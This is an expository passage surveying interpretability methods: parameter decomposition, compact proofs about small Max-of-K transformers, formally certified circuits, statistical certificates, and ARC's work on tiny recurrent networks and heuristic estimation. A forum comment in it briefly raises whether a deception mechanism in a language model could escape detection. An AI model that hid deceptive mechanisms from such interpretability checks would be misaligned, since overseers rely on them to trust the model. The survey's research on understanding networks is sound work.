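VPD gives a much shorter description of the weights used at one token, but not necessarily of the whole network. Identifying which 205 of the 10,000 pieces are used takes about 2,700 bits. Writing out those pieces takes far more, since each contains between 1,536 and 3,840 numbers, but still only 1 to 3% as many bits as writing out all the decomposed weights. Writing out all 10,000 pieces would take between 15 and 38 million numbers, compared with 28 million in the original matrices.

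Bushnaq and colleagues want short descriptions of a network's computation, but they acknowledge that a short description of the weights it uses is only a proxy. Two pieces that feed the same neuron might together compute "and" or "or", depending on the neuron's threshold, and a list of the pieces doesn't show which. The paper's graphs show how strongly one piece influences another but not the function that connects them, so nobody could calculate the network's output from a graph alone. The researchers also have no general measure of how simple a piece's computation is, and no reason to think their current penalties are the best choice.

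### Combining explanations of single inputs

The adversary is also meant to help build an account of the whole network from explanations of single inputs. Bushnaq and colleagues use a deliberately useless decomposition to show what could go wrong. It has one piece for each training text, which produces the right output for that text by itself and is marked as important only there. One leftover piece makes the sum equal the original weights. This decomposition gives perfect outputs with only one piece per text, but it is a lookup table that doesn't explain how the network works.

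Requiring the output to stay the same no matter which unimportant pieces are removed rules this out. If the pieces for other texts are unimportant, switching some of them back on must not change the output, but in the lookup table it would.

Suppose the network needs the set of pieces S1 for input 1 and S2 for input 2. Any piece in S2 but not S1 is unimportant on input 1, so keeping it should do no harm there, and the same is true of pieces in S1 but not S2 on input 2. A network containing every piece from either set should therefore give the right output on both inputs. Adding more inputs this way could lead to an account of bracket closing in general, and eventually of the whole network. Ameisen and colleagues' single-prompt graphs can't be combined like this.

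A small test of this reasoning uses the princess prompt and a matching prompt about a prince. Their graphs have 150 and 160 pieces, with 95 in common, so the combined set has 215. If the reasoning holds, the combined set should predict "her" for the princess and "his" for the prince. The six-piece graphs don't combine this way, because the six pieces for the prince also predict "his" for the princess. Bushnaq and colleagues don't know how much resistance to an adversary is needed for explanations to combine, or whether their decomposition has enough.

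### A simplified model made of real parts

According to the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), it is still unsettled how far parameter decomposition scales and how to interpret its results. In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) tested VPD on single matrices from larger models. For one matrix from Gemma-2-2B, a judge asked to spot the odd passage out was right 20% of the time with VPD's pieces, which is no better than chance, and 62% of the time with pieces from their own method. VPD needs careful tuning, so a test by the developers of a rival method may underestimate it, but the result suggests that the success on the 67-million-parameter model won't automatically carry over to larger ones.

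Cao and colleagues' method pairs each piece with an activation feature that switches it on, and trains the pieces to reproduce the matrix's output. They left out VPD's requirements that the pieces add up to the original weights and survive independent removal, because these had mixed or negative effects. They also show that a transcoder is a special case of their formulation, since each of its features reads along one direction and writes along another. So decomposing weights and fitting a substitute are less distinct than the argument from functional form implies.

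VPD still has an advantage over a substitute, because its pieces add up to the network. With all the pieces on, though, it matches the network on every input without simplifying anything, like the trivial model for adding three numbers. To explain a particular prediction, VPD keeps only a small subset of the pieces on, and that subset is a simplified model. VPD finds it with a search that favors smaller subsets and accepts some error.

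Choosing the subset also requires the importance predictor. Based on the dimensions Bushnaq and colleagues give, it has about 540 million parameters, eight times as many as the network it helps to explain. It was trained on ordinary text to predict which pieces matter, so its scores could be wrong on unusual inputs even though the pieces still add up to the network's weights.

A commenter on the forum post announcing the work, also titled *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, worried that the method relies on each piece mattering on only a few tokens, while a mechanism for deception might be active on many. According to a reply, some query and key pieces do matter on almost every token, but VPD would struggle to separate several mechanisms in one layer if all of them were always active.

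VPD therefore fits the thesis that the strongest methods search for simplified models, although it builds them from the network's own weights. These models hold on text like the training data, when unimportant pieces are set to strengths between 0 and 1 in ways that a short adversarial search can't exploit. The German edit went outside these conditions because its best version gave the piece a negative strength. French and Spanish survived the edit, but VPD's training hadn't tested negative strengths.

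## Guarantees over a whole domain: proofs for Max-of-K transformers and certified circuits

Bushnaq and colleagues' adversary may miss a damaging set of removals that a longer search might find, and only a proof can rule out every failure on a domain. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) wrote proofs about small transformers that output the largest of K numbers. They used their understanding of each network to make the proof shorter than a check of every input, so the proof's length and strength also measure how well they understood the network.

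### How the network finds the largest number

In the main experiments, each input is four numbers from 0 to 63, so there are 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs. The transformer has one layer, one attention head, no MLP and vectors of 32 numbers, for a total of about 8,300 weights. Gross and colleagues trained 151 such networks from different random starting points, each on less than 2.5% of the possible inputs. On average, the networks answer 99.92% of all inputs correctly.

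From the last position, the head attends far more to larger numbers than to smaller ones, then copies whatever it attends to. Raising a number by 1 multiplies the attention it receives by about 3.4. On the input "10, 50, 52, 30", the 52 gets about 12 times as much attention as the 50, or 92% of the total, and the other two get almost none. The copying step then favours 52 as the answer.

Other parts of the network have little effect on accuracy. Removing the influence of position on attention left average accuracy at 99.9%. Copying is unreliable for numbers below about 7, but this matters only when all four numbers are that small, which happens on about 0.01% of inputs.

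### From 16.8 million cases to 6,301

Each proof consists of a program that calculates a number from the network's weights, and an argument that this number can't exceed the network's true accuracy, whatever the weights are. The length of the proof is roughly the number of operations the program performs. The brute-force program runs the network on every input, which gives the exact accuracy and requires no understanding of how the network works. At the other extreme, a program that always outputs 0 gives a valid but useless lower bound.

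The first saving comes from an attention head's output being a weighted average, which can't be worse than the worst value being averaged. The program therefore only has to check "pure" inputs, which contain the largest number, the last number and copies of at most one other. For the input "10, 52, 30, 7", these are the inputs that end in 7 and otherwise mix 52s with copies of one other number from the list. If the network answers 52 on all of them, it must also answer 52 on the original. The actual theorem is more complicated, because changing a number also changes the weights in the average. The program assumes the worst possible order, so it doesn't have to check different orders separately.

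The next step reduces computation further by using the finding that small numbers receive little attention. If the third number is well below the largest, its exact value hardly matters, so the program can treat all such numbers as one case and assume the worst effect that any of them could have. The required gap is typically between 1 and 5. If a smaller number is closer to the largest than that, the program counts the input as a failure without checking it. In the network that Gross and colleagues examined most closely, about 6.9% of inputs are counted as failures for this reason.

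For four numbers of which the largest is m, there are 2m² + 4m + 1 pure cases. Merging the small numbers leaves 3m + 4 of them, or one if m is 0. Adding these up over every possible m gives the totals for K = 4 below, and the same reasoning gives those for K = 20:

| Task | All inputs | Pure cases | After merging small numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 numbers from 0 to 9 | 10,000 | 760 | 172 |
| 4 numbers from 0 to 63 | 16,777,216 | 178,816 | 6,301 |
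| 20 numbers from 0 to 63 | 1.3 × 10³⁶ | 1,576,576 | 39,565 |

The number of operations falls even faster than the number of cases, because the shorter programs calculate a table for each component once and then look values up. But each shortcut also loosens the bound. These are averages over the 151 networks:

| Proof | Operations | Accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% |
| Pure cases | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
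| Small numbers merged | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| Small numbers merged, without the averaging trick | 2²¹ | 34.9% |

The averaging trick deals with quantities that depend on the same number. Suppose one part of the network contributes y to a score and another contributes −y, where y can be anything from 0 to 10. The total is always 0. A program that takes the lowest value of each part separately gets 0 − 10 = −10, because it uses y = 0 for the first part and y = 10 for the second. Moving the average effect of y from one part to the other before finding the worst case removes most of this error. Here it doubled the accuracy the program could prove.

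Reducing the computation matters more for longer inputs. For 20 numbers, brute force would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, which is 2⁷⁰ times as many as training GPT-3. The program for pure cases takes less than two minutes and proves an average accuracy of 88.4%.

### What the bound measures

A wrong explanation can't produce a bound that is too high, because the argument holds for any weights. It can only produce a low one. The guarantee also covers every valid input, with no sampling error. (It does treat the computer's rounded arithmetic as exact, a gap that Gross and colleagues leave to future work.)

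The program also shows where the guarantee holds, because it accepts or rejects whole groups of inputs. One group might contain all inputs that end with the number 7 and whose largest number is 52, with all the others at least 3 smaller. Pîslar and colleagues' regions for adding three numbers had no such description. Because the program handles each group separately, it can bound accuracy when some inputs are more common than others, or when an adversary chooses them.

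Gross and colleagues compared 102 proof strategies: brute force, the proof from pure cases, and 100 variants that merge small numbers. They measured how much understanding a strategy uses by counting the values it reads from the network without explaining them, where a lower count means more understanding. A table with two unexplained values for each of 64 numbers counts as 128. The total is about 2³⁰ for brute force, 2¹⁴ for pure cases, and 2¹² to 2¹³ for the shorter proofs, so shorter proofs generally use more understanding. They failed to shorten the part of the proof about copying, and they link this to not knowing how the network copies 64 different numbers through vectors with only 32 entries.

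Across all strategies, those that use more understanding of the network prove lower accuracy, because they simplify the network more. Among proofs of the same type, however, a more accurate simplification gives a better bound. For example, some strategies replace the table of attention scores with its strongest pattern, which is that larger numbers get more attention. On average, this pattern is about 620 times as strong as the next one. The bound tended to be higher in networks where this ratio was greater, but the ratio explained only 41% of the variation even for the strategy with the clearest trend. Bounds are therefore a fair way to compare explanations only when the proofs are of similar length.

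### Small errors that add up

Once a program replaces the attention scores with their strongest patterns, it has to bound what is left over. In the network that the researchers examined most closely, raising a number by 1 raises its attention score by about 7 (before the network rescales the scores). The leftover part changes the difference between two scores by at most 1.85, about a quarter of one such step. But finding this out requires multiplying four matrices together, and the shorter proofs are meant to avoid that work. Cheaper methods give much looser limits:

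| How the program bounds the leftover part | Largest possible effect | Equivalent change in the number |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply all four matrices | 1.85 | 0.3 |
| Multiply some of them and bound the rest | 5.67 | 0.8 |
| Multiply the most that each matrix can stretch a vector | 43 | 6 |
| Bound each multiplication in turn | 97 | 14 |
| Multiply the overall sizes of the matrices | 2,732 | 390 |

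The numbers only go up to 63, so the last limit would let any number attract the most attention, and the proof would show nothing. Going from 5.67 to 97 lowers the accuracy proved for this network from 64% to 29%.

The leftover matrices look like random noise, so positive and negative terms mostly cancel when the matrices are multiplied, but a worst-case proof has to cover the case where nothing cancels. Suppose every entry is 1 or −1 at random. Each entry of a product of two such matrices is a sum of 32 terms. Its size is usually around 5.7, but a proof that ignores the signs can only bound it by 32. After three multiplications, the worst case is about 5.7³, or 180, times the typical size.

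Gross and colleagues suspect there is often no short explanation for why such errors cancel. If so, even a perfect understanding of the structured part of a model would not produce a short proof, and the problem would probably get worse with each added layer. They suggest settling for estimates that are weaker than proofs and treat the unstructured part as typical noise.

### A proof that found a gap in an explanation

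*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) later applied the method to networks with a layer of ReLU neurons. In its main task, a network combines two rearrangements of five objects. The 120 possible rearrangements give 14,400 input pairs. Researchers had already disagreed about the algorithm such networks use. One team had concluded that they multiply matrices representing the rearrangements, and another that each neuron treats certain sets of rearrangements as identical.

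Wu and colleagues found a structure that accounts for both observations. Each group of neurons uses a small set of vectors, such as five evenly spaced points on a sphere in four dimensions, and applying a rearrangement to the set only changes the order of its vectors. The group has a neuron for each pair of vectors in the set. Adding up these neurons' outputs gives each possible answer a score that depends only on how it differs from the correct one. An idealised network of this kind therefore treats all 14,400 questions alike, so running it on one question is enough to check it on all of them.

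The verifying program builds the idealised network and calculates the correct answer's lead in its scores. For each question, it then bounds how much the real network's differences from the ideal scores could reduce that lead. If the lead is 10 and could fall by at most 8, the real network must be right. If it could fall by 12, the program counts the question as a failure.

The program proved at least 95% accuracy for 45 of 100 trained networks, in about a third of the time brute force takes (0.75 seconds against 2.2). It proved nothing for most of the others. Wu and colleagues inspected these and found that many departed from the explanation, for example by lacking neurons for some pairs of vectors. Among the 55 networks without such departures, the proved accuracy averaged 91.7%. All 100 networks fitted both earlier descriptions, so those descriptions alone would not have revealed the difference.

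The explanation based on identical treatment gave a bound of 0% for every network. Its proponents had supported it with interventions, but Wu and colleagues repeated the interventions on a network for which the explanation can't be right and got results in the same direction. In this case the proof was a more discriminating test than the interventions. But a bound of 0% is not strong evidence against an explanation, because turning an informal explanation into a program takes judgement, and a better translation might have given a higher bound.

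*Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) extends the approach to networks that do modular addition. Earlier explanations described what the ReLU layer in these networks outputs, but not how it computes that output. The paper interprets the layer as approximating an integral with a sum over neurons, and supports this with a formal proof. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs for grading any causal explanation on accuracy and simplicity together. This works in principle, but the networks in these studies are all tiny and perform tasks with known correct answers.

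### Circuits that hold throughout a region

For most networks, nobody can write down the correct answer to every input. A proof can still compare a circuit with the network it came from. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, search for circuits in image networks and accept one only if a verifier proves that it matches the network throughout a continuous region. They define two properties, each with a tolerance δ:

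- A circuit is input-robust if its output stays within δ of the network's on every input in the region, when everything outside the circuit has a fixed value such as zero. The region consists of a few chosen images and every image that differs from one of them by at most ε in each pixel.
- A circuit is patching-robust if its output on each chosen image stays within δ of the network's, whatever values the parts outside the circuit take, as long as some input in the region would produce those values.

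A small example shows why testing single points isn't enough. Suppose a network computes ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − 1) and a circuit keeps only the first neuron. At x = 1 their outputs agree because the second neuron is off. At x = 1.1 that neuron is on, and the outputs differ by 0.1. If ε is 0.1 and δ is 0.05, the circuit passes at x = 1 but isn't input-robust.

Patching-robustness resembles Bushnaq and colleagues' adversarial test of their weight pieces, except that a verifier can prove that no setting breaks the explanation.

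Verifiers are programs that take a network and a set of inputs and try to prove that the output stays within given limits. Hadad and colleagues use one called α,β-CROWN, which bounds the range of each neuron and, when those bounds are too loose, splits the problem into cases. Verifiers normally handle one network, but checking robustness requires comparing two, so the researchers join the network and a copy of the circuit into a single larger network.

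The input-robustness test gives both halves the same input, and the verifier checks whether their outputs can differ by more than δ. The patching-robustness test gives the circuit the chosen image and the full network an image that can vary over the whole region. The full network's activations fill in the parts that the circuit lacks.

The search starts with the whole network and tries to remove one part at a time, keeping each removal that passes the check. Hadad and colleagues compared this with the same search using an ordinary test on the chosen images alone. Each circuit had to cover three images of one class or, for TaxiNet, a network that steers a taxiing aircraft from runway images, three images on which the network's error was small:

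| Network | Parts | Average circuit size, ordinary test | Average circuit size, verifier | Ordinary circuits that are input-robust | Average time with verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 31 neurons | 12.6 | 15.8 | 19.2% | 10 minutes |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 48 filters | 28.9 | 29.6 | 27.6% | 17 minutes |
| Everyday objects (CIFAR-10) | 72 filters | 16.5 | 19.2 | 46.5% | 50 minutes |
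| Aircraft taxiing (TaxiNet) | 8 filters | 5.8 | 6.8 | 9.5% | 3 minutes |

The ordinary search takes less than half a second. All the circuits found with the verifier are input-robust because the search accepts no others. Most ordinary circuits fail on inputs close to the images used to find them, and the circuits with a guarantee have only one to three more parts on average.

The ordinary search is a weak baseline, though, because it never tests a circuit on altered images. Adding a few hundred random alterations would take little compute and might catch many of the failures. Hadad and colleagues don't report a comparison with such a search.

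The results for patching are similar. Between 33% and 63% of the circuits found by setting the missing parts to zero or to their average were patching-robust, depending on the network and method. Searches with the verifier took 3 to 90 minutes on average. On CIFAR-10, they kept about 66 of the 72 filters, which simplifies the network very little, although the ordinary searches in that experiment kept nearly as many.

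Each certificate also covers only slight alterations of three images, which is narrower than "continuous region" suggests. For the classifiers, it concerns only the score of the correct class, so the circuit could still wrongly score another class higher.

### Four kinds of minimal circuit

A robust circuit is useful only if it is also small. Hadad and colleagues distinguish four meanings of "minimal". Their example network has two inputs, x1 and x2, each 0 or 1, and six parts. Part 1 holds x2, parts 2 and 3 hold x1, parts 4 and 5 hold x1 XOR x2 (1 if the inputs differ, otherwise 0), and part 6 is always 0. The network combines all six with XOR, so the matching pairs cancel and the output is x2.

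| Kind of minimality | What it requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | There is at least one part whose removal breaks the circuit | Parts 1 to 5 |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single part breaks it | Parts 1, 2 and 3 |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of parts breaks it | Parts 2 and 4 |
| Cardinally minimal | No circuit with fewer parts works | Part 1 |

A search that removes one part at a time can get stuck on a circuit with parts 1, 2 and 3 if parts 2 and 3 cancel each other and the only safe change is to remove both. If adding parts to a working circuit never breaks it, this can't happen, and a single pass through the parts always ends in a subset-minimal circuit.

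Hadad and colleagues prove that requiring both kinds of robustness has this effect under two conditions. The region for patching must include the region for inputs, and any combination of values that the parts can take separately must also be possible jointly. This holds because a patching-robust circuit already tolerates every possible value of a missing part, including the value the part would have if it were put back. The second condition is demanding because neurons that read the same pixels tend to vary together, so many combinations of their values never occur on any one image.

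Under the same conditions, one can also calculate a lower limit on the size of a circuit. If removing part A breaks the network, and so does removing B and C together, then every working circuit needs A and at least one of B and C, so it has at least two parts. In tests on 50 images of digits, some circuits from the one-at-a-time search reached this limit.

### Certificates for averages

Asiaee's Certified Interventional Fidelity bounds the average disagreement between a network and its explanation, rather than guaranteeing a result for every case. The evaluator first specifies how to sample inputs and interventions. The certificate then gives, for example, 95% confidence that the network and the explanation disagree on fewer than 10% of interventions sampled this way.

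An ordinary margin of error is valid only if the evaluator fixes the number of tests in advance. In practice, people check results as they come in and stop when the results look good, which makes an explanation seem better than it is. Asiaee uses margins that stay valid however often the evaluator checks. In the more efficient version, an imaginary gambler starts with one unit of money and, before each test, bets against the claim that the average disagreement is 10%. If the claim is true, the gambler has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20 units, so the evaluator can reject the claim with 95% confidence if that happens.

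If every test shows agreement, the largest bet that Asiaee allows multiplies the money by 1 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 1.05 each time. After 62 tests the money has grown by a factor of 1.05⁶², just over 20, which is enough to certify less than 10% disagreement. The best reduced version of the digit network needed 64 swaps when each unit had a 10% chance of being swapped. With a simpler formula that ignores how much the results vary, it needed 1,141 swaps.

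The method also works for language models. Asiaee tested circuits for the task with Mary and John in GPT-2 small, which has about 124 million parameters. The test runs the network on a corrupted prompt, replaces the circuit's activations with those from the clean prompt, and measures how much of the clean prompt's preference for "Mary" returns. For a circuit of 13 heads, 102 prompts were enough to certify an average recovery of at least 90%, and 357 to certify 95%. A circuit of three heads needed 110 prompts for 90% and 840 for 95%. The score counts any recovery above 100% as 100%, so a circuit that produces a stronger preference than the whole network scores the same as one that matches it.

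An evaluator can also oversample interventions that seem likely to fail, as long as each result gets less weight the more its kind was oversampled. This helps find failures, but it raised the number of swaps needed to certify the best digit network from 64 to 131.

### What each guarantee costs

The three methods guarantee different things, so their costs are only roughly comparable:

| | Compact proofs | Certified circuits | Certified averages |
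|---|---|---|---|
| What is certain | The network is right on at least a stated share of all inputs | Circuit and network differ by at most δ everywhere in a region | Nothing; the average score passes a threshold with 95% confidence |
| What a person must supply | An explanation and a program that uses it | A network, a region and a tolerance | An explanation, a score and a sampling rule |
| Typical cost | Under two minutes for 20 numbers, after much work by hand | 3 to 90 minutes per circuit | About 60 to several thousand tests |
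| Size of the networks in these studies | One layer; about 13,000 parameters in the largest Max-of-K transformer | Up to about 270,000 parameters | Up to 124 million parameters |

Compact proofs combine features of the other two. They bound the average accuracy over all inputs by reasoning about the worst case in each group of inputs, so the bound is certain.

The computation needed for a worst-case guarantee depends on the network. Exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-hard, so no known method avoids very long running times in the worst case. Hadad and colleagues stop each query after 45 seconds, and even on their small networks the final robustness check on ordinary circuits ran out of time in 1 to 5% of cases. The number of tests needed to certify an average doesn't depend on the network's size, though each test takes more compute on a larger network. Averages are therefore the only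 one of the three that anyone could certify for a current language model.

But the number of tests does depend on how rare a failure the evaluator wants to exclude. After n tests without a failure, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n, so excluding failures that occur once in a million inputs takes about three million tests. A worst-case guarantee excludes such failures inside the region without extra computation.

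A worst-case guarantee also holds for any mixture of inputs from its domain, even one chosen to cause failures, whereas an average holds only under the stated sampling rule, which an attacker need not follow. Neither certificate covers inputs outside the stated domain. For example, a certificate of 95% recovery on ordinary prompts about Mary and John would not guarantee that recovery on prompts that repeat both names, where the published circuit gave a misleading picture of GPT-2.

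## Networks that find the second-largest number: how far full understanding has got

Gross and colleagues suggested that researchers could settle for estimates that treat the unstructured part of a network as typical noise where proofs become too loose. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which supported their work on compact proofs, has built its research programme on such estimates. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (2024) argues that proof is too strict a standard for large networks, whereas an estimate can assume that a network's parts don't interact in unexpected ways until someone points out that they do. Gabriel Wu applied this idea to the networks that find the largest of K numbers in *max of k Heuristic Estimator* (2024), and the estimates were much closer to the true accuracy than the proved bounds.

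ARC's *AlgZoo*, released in January 2026, is a collection of trained networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters, meant as test cases for complete understanding. The largest one ARC more or less fully understands has 32 parameters. The networks ARC has studied longest read a list of numbers one at a time and give the position of the second-largest. These networks are recurrent, like the ones from which Weiss and colleagues extracted automata.

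### Two ways to grade an explanation

ARC considers an explanation of a network's accuracy to be a mechanistic estimate, one that deduces the accuracy from the weights. Sampling, by contrast, runs the network on random inputs and assumes that it behaves similarly on the rest. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, Winer (2026) says that ARC's working rule is never to assume that unseen behaviour resembles seen behaviour, but that ARC has no clear definition of "mechanistic".

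Suppose a circuit reads 100 bits, but we know that only the first ten affect its yes-or-no output. That leaves 1,024 cases, and we have time to check only 512 of them. If 250 of those give "yes", sampling would put the overall rate at 250 / 512, or 48.8%. A mechanistic estimator would count half of the unchecked cases as "yes", because we have no reason to expect that they also lean towards "no". Its estimate is therefore (250 + 256) / 1,024, or 49.4%.

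One can make a crude mechanistic estimate without looking at any weights, for example by guessing that a network choosing among ten positions is right 10% of the time. ARC therefore grades estimates, and its more practical measure is squared error for a given amount of computing. Running a network with accuracy p on N random inputs estimates p with an expected squared error of p(1 − p) / N, and a good mechanistic estimate should do at least as well with the same amount of computing. A single estimate could be close by luck, so ARC adds noise to the weights and averages the squared error over the resulting networks.

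The other yardstick, surprise accounting, resembles description length:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise that remains given the explanation

Both parts are measured in bits. ARC illustrates this with a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates that takes eight bits and outputs "true" on all 256 inputs. The top and bottom halves take the same bits, and a final gate combines their outputs.

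| What the explanation points out | Its own bits | Bits left over | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is OR, which is true three quarters of the time | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| The NOT gates in the two halves also follow a pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Every AND in one half also faces an OR in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

The last row means that one half is the negation of the other, and "something or its negation" is always true. Knowing only the pattern of NOT gates leaves almost as much to explain as before, but knowing the pattern of AND and OR gates as well leaves nothing to explain.

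ARC calls an understanding full when the total surprise is as low as the number of bits of optimisation used to select the network. For example, picking the best of 1,024 random networks is ten bits of optimisation. By this standard, a lookup table can be an adequate explanation if nothing shorter exists.

### Ten parameters and six regions

The smallest of the three networks that ARC walks through has two hidden neurons and reads two numbers, x0 and x1. The second-largest of two numbers is simply the smaller one. After a harmless rescaling, the first step splits x0 into its positive and negative parts. If x0 is positive, the hidden neurons end up holding

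a = max(0, x1 − p·x0)

b = max(0, r·x0 − x1)

where p is between 0 and 1 and r is at least 1. The network scores each position and picks the higher score. The lead of x1's position over x0's is B·b − A·a, where A and B are positive. This divides the inputs with positive x0 into three regions:

| Region | Active neurons | Lead of x1's position |
|---|---|---|
| x1 below p·x0 | b | B(r·x0 − x1), always positive |
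| x1 between p·x0 and r·x0 | both | (A·p + B·r)·x0 − (A + B)·x1 |
| x1 above r·x0 | a | −A(x1 − p·x0), always negative |

The network's answer is always right in the top and bottom rows. In the middle region, which contains the line where x0 equals x1, the network is right everywhere only if A·p + B·r equals A + B. Negative values of x0 give three more regions with the same pattern. ARC found that training had made the two coefficients equal to within about one part in 2,048 in both middle regions.

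The error rate can be calculated from geometry. Multiplying both inputs by the same positive number never changes the answer, so only the direction of the point (x0, x1) matters. ARC draws the inputs from a standard Gaussian distribution, which makes every direction equally likely. A mismatch of 1/2,048 tilts the network's boundary away from the true one by about 1/4,096 of a radian in each middle region. Together the two gaps cover 1/2,048 of the 2π radians in a full circle, which gives an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate. Getting this close by sampling would have taken tens of thousands of runs.

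This result depends on the numbers being drawn from a Gaussian distribution. If both were drawn uniformly from 0 to 1, the same mismatch would cause an error in about 1 of 4,096 pairs, roughly three times as often. An adversary who picked nearly equal numbers could make the network fail far more often.

ARC's count of the surprise comes to about 40 bits:

- 14 bits for the signs of all ten parameters and for whether each of the four recurrent weights is above or below 1 in size
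- 4 bits for which coefficient is larger in each of the four outer regions
- 22 bits for the two near-equalities, at 11 bits each

The 4 bits in the middle look redundant. In an outer region only one hidden neuron is active, and which coefficient is larger depends only on whether p, r or their counterparts for negative x0 are above 1, which the first item already covers. So 36 bits should be enough. ARC considers its total a plausible match for the optimisation that selected the network, since making the coefficients nearly equal probably took some optimisation during training. ARC did not measure that optimisation, so calling the network "fully understood" is reasonable but has not been shown to be correct.

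### Thirty-two parameters

Checking the regions one at a time works only for very small networks, because the number of regions grows exponentially with the number of steps. Checking them all would soon take more bits than the weights contain and more computation than sampling.

The next network has four hidden neurons, takes three numbers as input and is right 98.5% of the time. ARC found approximate symmetries in it, which let them use one calculation to approximate several regions that are nearly mirror images. Two versions of the estimate exploit different symmetries and use different amounts of computing. Both are roughly as efficient as sampling, a much weaker result than for the 10-parameter network. ARC says that it "more-or-less" has a full understanding but is less sure of this.

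### Neurons that leave one number out

The 432-parameter network has 16 hidden neurons, reads ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time. It has far too many regions to check, so ARC looked for neurons with a recognisable job and found a few that depend almost entirely on one another. In round numbers, four of them update as follows when a new number x arrives, with the old values on the right:

neuron 2 = neuron 2 + neuron 4

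neuron 4 = max(0, x − neuron 2 − neuron 4)

neuron 7 = max(0, neuron 2 + neuron 4 − x)

neuron 6 = max(0, neuron 2 − x)

On the sequence 3, 1, 5, 2 they take these values:

| Number read | Neuron 2 | Neuron 4 | Neuron 7 | Neuron 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 5 | 0 | 3 | 1 |

Neurons 2 and 4 always add up to the largest number so far. Neuron 7 holds the difference between that largest number and the latest one. Neuron 6 holds the same difference, but ignores the number just before the latest when finding the largest. In the last row, neuron 6 holds 1, and adding the latest number, 2, gives 3, the largest number in the list apart from the 5. Neuron 1 works like neuron 6, but ignores the number two places before the latest instead.

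Leaving out a number changes the maximum only if that number was the largest, and the new maximum is then the second-largest number. ARC used this idea to build a network by hand that computes all ten leave-one-out maxima with 22 hidden neurons and is right 99% of the time.

The hand-built network shows that leave-one-out maxima are a good way to do the task, but not that the trained network does it this way. ARC has accounted for only five of the trained network's 16 neurons, and most of the other 11 have dense connections. ARC has no map from most of the trained neurons to the hand-built ones, so it lacks an alignment in the causal abstraction sense. The trained network's weights are also only approximately round numbers, and rounding them causes larger errors for more complicated neurons.

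The hand-built network makes about a fifth as many mistakes as the trained one, so it can't be used to explain why the trained one fails on 4.7% of inputs. Using its 99% accuracy as an estimate for the trained network would give an error of 3.7 percentage points, which is about the typical error from running the trained network on 33 random lists. Weiss and colleagues had a similar problem, because their automaton described the task perfectly but matched the network only on ordinary strings. In the 10-parameter case, ARC could also build a perfect network by hand, but it got its estimate by measuring how far the trained weights were from perfect.

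### The open challenge

ARC asked outsiders for a mechanistic method that matches sampling on the 432-parameter network. Commenters soon found more structure. One described four neurons fairly well in terms of the largest number, the second-largest and the time since the largest appeared. Another reported that the network gets every answer right when all inputs except the two largest are set to zero. But both findings described patterns in observed activations, and nobody turned them into an estimate from the weights. About six months after the release, Hilton, who leads research at ARC, called the progress "fairly marginal" and said the challenge was not much closer to a solution.

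Later in 2026, a commenter made a bolder claim on *Returning to ARC*, a post by Paul Christiano, ARC's executive director. The commenter described a private tool that supposedly calculates the network's accuracy exactly, and posted a summary written by the AI model Claude Fable. According to the summary, the network errs only when two numbers next to each other in rank are too close in value, and the calculated accuracy is 0.953019, identical to the sampled figure.

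The perfect match is a reason for doubt. A sampled accuracy has random error, and it would take hundreds of billions of samples to reliably match even an exact calculation to six decimal places. One would expect a perfect match from sorting the errors in one sample into categories and adding them up again. The summary also doesn't report squared error for a given amount of computing, which the challenge requires. In the same discussion, Christiano wrote in *Returning to ARC* (2026) that explaining the AlgZoo models "would be a huge milestone for us".

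### Better than sampling on random networks

ARC has had more success with untrained networks. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) estimate the average output of an MLP with random weights over Gaussian inputs without running the network.

For example, suppose a single neuron computes max(0, 3·x1 + 4·x2), where x1 and x2 are independent standard Gaussians. The sum 3·x1 + 4·x2 is then Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation √(3² + 4²) = 5. The average of a ReLU applied to a zero-mean Gaussian is the Gaussian's standard deviation divided by √(2π), so the neuron's average output is 5/√(2π), or about 1.99.

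Deeper in the network the sums are no longer exactly Gaussian, so the method carries summary statistics called cumulants from layer to layer. First-order cumulants are averages, second-order ones are variances and covariances, and higher orders measure departures from a Gaussian. With cumulants up to order K and layers n neurons wide, the squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/nᴷ as n grows.

For a fixed depth and a small enough target error, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues prove that their best algorithm needs about n times less computing than sampling. The proof covers polynomial activation functions, but their experiments use ReLU. At a width of 256, the best versions needed around 1,000 times fewer arithmetic operations than sampling with two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times fewer with four. With eight layers, the fourth-order version did worse than sampling. The method often takes longer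 to run than sampling even when it uses fewer operations, because ARC has made little effort to optimise the code.

The advantage is largest for rare events. With roughly the computing needed for 5,695 samples, the method estimated probabilities of about 1 in 570,000 with a relative error under 30%. Sampling with the same amount of computing would almost always produce no such event, giving an estimate of zero.

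These algorithms remain weak on deep networks. ARC and AIcrowd ran a contest to improve on them. In the warm-up round, which used networks with eight hidden layers, the best entries seemed to combine cumulants with small learned networks, and many competitors appeared to have used language models to write their entries. The next round used networks with 32 layers. According to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, the best methods in that round tended to be variations of sampling, so the organisers made the networks wider and shallower for the final round.

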